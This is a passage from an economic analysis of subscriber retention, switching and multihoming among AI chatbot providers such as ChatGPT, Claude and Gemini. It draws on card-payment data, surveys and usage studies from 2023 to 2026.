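Subscribers are most likely to leave in their first month. OpenAI kept 77% of its new subscribers after one month, when it would have kept 94% if the rate were constant. Those who remained then left at about 5% a month. Many people evidently pay once, perhaps to finish a project or try a new model, while the others stay for about another 20 months on average if the 5% rate continues.

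Retention for ChatGPT is higher in other datasets. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses emailed receipts to follow people who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who did not also pay for Claude were still subscribers, a rate that would leave about 65% after a year. But many of these people had already stayed past the first month, when subscribers are more likely to cancel, and YipitData may have missed some cancellations.

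The gap is harder to explain in Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*, which found that 89% of ChatGPT's customers were still paying after one quarter and 74% after three. Earnest may have looked at an earlier period, and it may also have counted anyone who paid at any time during the later quarter, which would hide some cancellations.

The bank PNC found that AI subscriptions lasted seven months on average and concluded that they were "getting stickier", according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Seven months is close to the bottom of the range in the table. If PNC included subscriptions that were still running, those will last longer than it measured.

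Netflix is an imperfect comparison because someone who cancels it can no longer watch, while someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription can keep using OpenAI's free version. The free version can explain only part of the gap, though, since Spotify has one too and still keeps almost 70% of its subscribers. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, also mentions a median of 91% for business software, but that figure measures revenue from companies.

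Not everyone who keeps paying wants the service. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) found that cancellations jump in months when a customer's card is replaced and the customer has to renew actively. It estimated that inertia roughly doubles what sellers earn from subscriptions. Netflix's 70% and OpenAI's 45% probably both include people who have forgotten to cancel.

### Where they go

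Most people who stop paying for ChatGPT do not seem to become paying customers of a rival. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of the four companies and 2.4% paid OpenAI, so about 0.5% paid a rival but not OpenAI. If 2% of consumers had been paying for ChatGPT a year earlier and 55% of them had left, these former subscribers would be 1.1% of consumers. At most half of them could have been paying a rival instead. The others would have switched to a free chatbot, stopped using AI, or tried a rival and left it too.

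Still, better models do attract or keep some customers. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of people who switched to it from another company or renewed rose by about 25% that month and 23% the next. A 25% rise would mean, for example, that 5 in 100 people did so instead of 4.

*Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*, a study of app-store data on seven assistants, found little sign that launches take users from rivals. From May 2023 to December 2025, big launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category. Charles River Associates cautions in *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) that these data leave out companies' contracts and API use. In a market growing this fast, a company can lose customers to a rival and still end the month with more than it had.

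After Anthropic released Claude 4.6, its share of buyers in April 2026 was three times what it had been in January, according to Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*. That implies a rise from about 0.17% of consumers to 0.5%. Even if all of these new customers had dropped ChatGPT to pay for Claude, OpenAI would have lost only about 12% of its subscribers. A campaign called QuitGPT was also urging people to cancel ChatGPT for political reasons at the time, so the new model may not have been the only cause of Claude's growth.

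YipitData followed 2,439 people who were already paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025. Over the next six months, 72.5% of them kept ChatGPT, about 8 percentage points less than the rate among ChatGPT subscribers who did not pay for Claude. Some people may therefore take out a second subscription before cancelling the first. But people paying for both made up less than 6% of the ChatGPT subscribers in the sample, so their extra cancellations amounted to about 0.4% of those subscribers.

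### A taste for AI or for one company

If many people who pay for Claude also pay for ChatGPT, the reason may be that the two services are more useful together, or that AI enthusiasts subscribe to many services. Which explanation is right matters for competition, because a company has less to fear from a rival whose product complements its own.

Egan and colleagues separate the two explanations with a model that builds on work by the economist Matthew Gentzkow. In the model, a person values ChatGPT at *a* and Claude at *b*. Having both is worth *a* + *b* + *g*, where *g* is positive if they work better together and negative if they overlap. An enthusiast has a high *a* and a high *b*, and so is likely to buy each service at some point. That person will tend to buy them in the same months if *g* is positive and in different months if it is negative. Because the economists can follow the same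 people for years, they can estimate *g* separately from a general enthusiasm for AI.

Researchers found that people differ a lot in how much they want AI and much less in which company they want it from. The correlation between people's taste for OpenAI's products and their taste for Anthropic's was 0.89, which means the two tastes share about 79% of their variation (0.89 squared). That leaves little room for brand loyalty. The services also overlap more than they used to.

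Customers are also sensitive to price. The estimated elasticity is about −4.6, which means that a 1% price rise loses about 4.6% of subscribers. By a standard rule, a company facing this elasticity earns the most when the gap between its price and the cost of serving one more customer is 1/4.6 of the price, or about 22%. On a $20 subscription, that margin is about $4.35. It could be much larger if customers were firmly locked in.

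*Beyond Benchmarks* asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would respond to a 25% price rise. Only 20% said they would switch to a competitor, while 43.5% said they would keep their plan. In total, 56.5% said they would downgrade, switch or stop using AI tools, which implies an elasticity of about −2.3. That is half the estimate from card payments, but the sample is small and the answers are hypothetical.

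A separate experiment suggests why so few people pay for chatbots. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports how much US users would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50, but the median was only $11.40, less than the usual $20 subscription. These amounts are for giving up every chatbot. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could use Gemini instead, so people would need less money to give up one company's chatbot.

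### Using several assistants

Estimates of multihoming among chatbot users run from under 10% to over 80%, depending on what researchers count.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Used two or more assistants in the past six months (*Beyond Benchmarks*) | 82% |
| Had tried a second assistant (Zou) | about 80% |
| Used different main assistants for different tasks (Zou) | about 43% |
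| ChatGPT's weekly users who also visited another big provider (Moore and Moore) | under 10% |
| Paid for more than one (Moore and Moore) | about 9% |

The highest figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks*, which surveyed 170 people recruited in late 2025, mainly through Reddit forums about technology. About 80% of them used AI chatbots daily, and half were software developers or students. Anyone who had tried Claude once in the previous six months and then gone back to ChatGPT could count as using both.

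*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) has a better sample, with 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026, weighted to match the age and education of AI users as a whole. Zou works at the company Profound. People often split their use by task. Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users overall but for 33% of those who used AI for coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%.

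The two lowest figures are from *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025), published by the venture capital firm a16z. They suggest that a typical ChatGPT user sticks with it in an ordinary week, even if they have tried Gemini. Trying a second assistant shows that switching is easy, but is weak evidence that people regularly compare assistants.

Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services was common but became less so as the models improved. This may be because the services have become closer substitutes. Suppose a programmer who also writes reports once valued ChatGPT at $25 a month, Claude at $25, and the two together at $48, because one was better at prose and the other at code. The second subscription added $23 of value, more than its $20 price. Now each is good at both tasks and worth $40 alone, but the two together are worth only $50. The second adds just $10,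 so the programmer drops one. This helps competition, because the programmer has little preference between the two and a small price cut could decide which one to keep.

A fall in multihoming, or using more than one assistant, could also mean that customers are becoming more loyal. People may have settled on one assistant because it has stored details about them, and stopped considering others. In that case, the same programmer would ignore a rival's price cut.

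Customers' responses to a rival's improvement or a price change can distinguish the two explanations. Loyal customers would stay, but customers switched more around new releases and were very sensitive to price. The evidence therefore favours the explanation that chatbots are closer substitutes for paying customers as a group, but it doesn't rule out a loyal minority, whose behaviour an average would hide.

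Two surveys show signs of such attachment. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had started with another chatbot rated it 2.82. In Zou's survey, 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. People may come to like a chatbot by using it, as many of the Google users paid to try Bing came to like Bing, but they may also choose one they already like. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

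### Developers and companies

Software developers who buy access to models switch faster than most consumers could. Many of them use OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one API, so trying another model can take little more than changing a name in the code. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage there at some point in 2025. None of the ten most used models that December had existed in February.

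When customers change models, however, they often stay with the same company. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor fell while usage of rival models barely moved. Usage of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also grew quickly that month without an obvious loss for anyone else.

*The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect*, an analysis by the venture capital firm a16z, emphasises how many early users stay with a model that suits them. Almost 35% of the people who began using Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter in June 2025 were still active five months later. That is a lot for a marketplace that users can leave so easily, but it is equivalent to a monthly retention rate of about 81%, lower than for any of the subscriptions in the first table.

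Demirer and colleagues also had data on companies that used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Yet most of these companies put over 90% of their usage into a single model, so they were probably just experimenting with the others. Most models on Azure were OpenAI's at the time, so a company using two models may still have had only one supplier.

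Large companies seem to add suppliers more often than they replace them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that only 11% of corporate teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Even so, OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%.

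An AI provider can lose market share without losing existing business if its customers give their new spending to a competitor. The average company's AI spending rose from about $4.5 million to $7 million over two years. If a company had spent the first $4.5 million entirely on OpenAI and the additional $2.5 million on Anthropic, OpenAI's share would have fallen to 64%, even though its revenue from that company hadn't fallen. Locking in existing business therefore protects a provider much less when most of the spending is still to come.

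### Who the card data leave out

Paying customers are a small share of chatbot users. Michigan Public (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers. Free users can leave without cancelling anything, but they have no monthly bill to prompt them to compare services. Nobody outside the AI companies has good data on how often free users switch.

Card records may also miss some paying customers. A subscription bought through Apple's App Store can appear on a statement as a payment to Apple, so a person who changed from paying OpenAI directly to paying through Apple could look like a lost customer. In Zou's survey, 25% of ChatGPT users said they paid for it themselves. *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates that 115 million US adults use chatbots. Together, these figures would put the number of paying ChatGPT users at about 25 million, while applying the card data to all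 US adults gives 6 or 7 million. Online survey panels probably attract keen users, so the true number may lie in between.

The card data also miss people who get an assistant through a bundle or an employer. A family that gets Copilot with Microsoft 365 pays Microsoft, which is not one of the four companies in the study, and may keep the subscription for Word and Excel. An employee whose employer pays for Gemini does not appear in the data either. In Zou's survey, only 28% of Copilot's paid plans were personal, compared with 79% of ChatGPT's. The missing users are the ones bundling is most likely to keep from switching, so the card data probably understate lock-in across the whole market.

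The data include users with years of stored memory, but the published results don't report them separately, and ChatGPT's fuller memory was only a year old when the records ended. Long-standing customers leave less often, but this doesn't prove that memory keeps them. The same pattern would appear if a fifth of new subscribers wanted ChatGPT for a single month and the rest left at a steady 5% a month, however much it remembered. In that case, 76% would remain after one month and 43% after a year, almost exactly OpenAI's actual retention rates. The overall leaving rate would fall only because the subscribers who wanted one month had left.

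A better test would compare people who received the feature at different times. Google, for example, introduced Gemini's default memory later in Europe than elsewhere, so its records could show whether European users left less often after they got it.

### ChatGPT and Gemini in late 2026

The user totals also suggest that no assistant has won the market yet. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two totals are not directly comparable, because someone who opens Gemini once a month counts as a monthly user but would be missing from most weekly counts.

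Zou's survey, which measures ChatGPT and Gemini use in the same way, found that in June 2026, 86% of US assistant users had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77% had used Gemini, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for only 25%. ChatGPT's lead is large, but 58% is far below the 90% of US searches that Google handled for years. Most ChatGPT users also already know at least one alternative.
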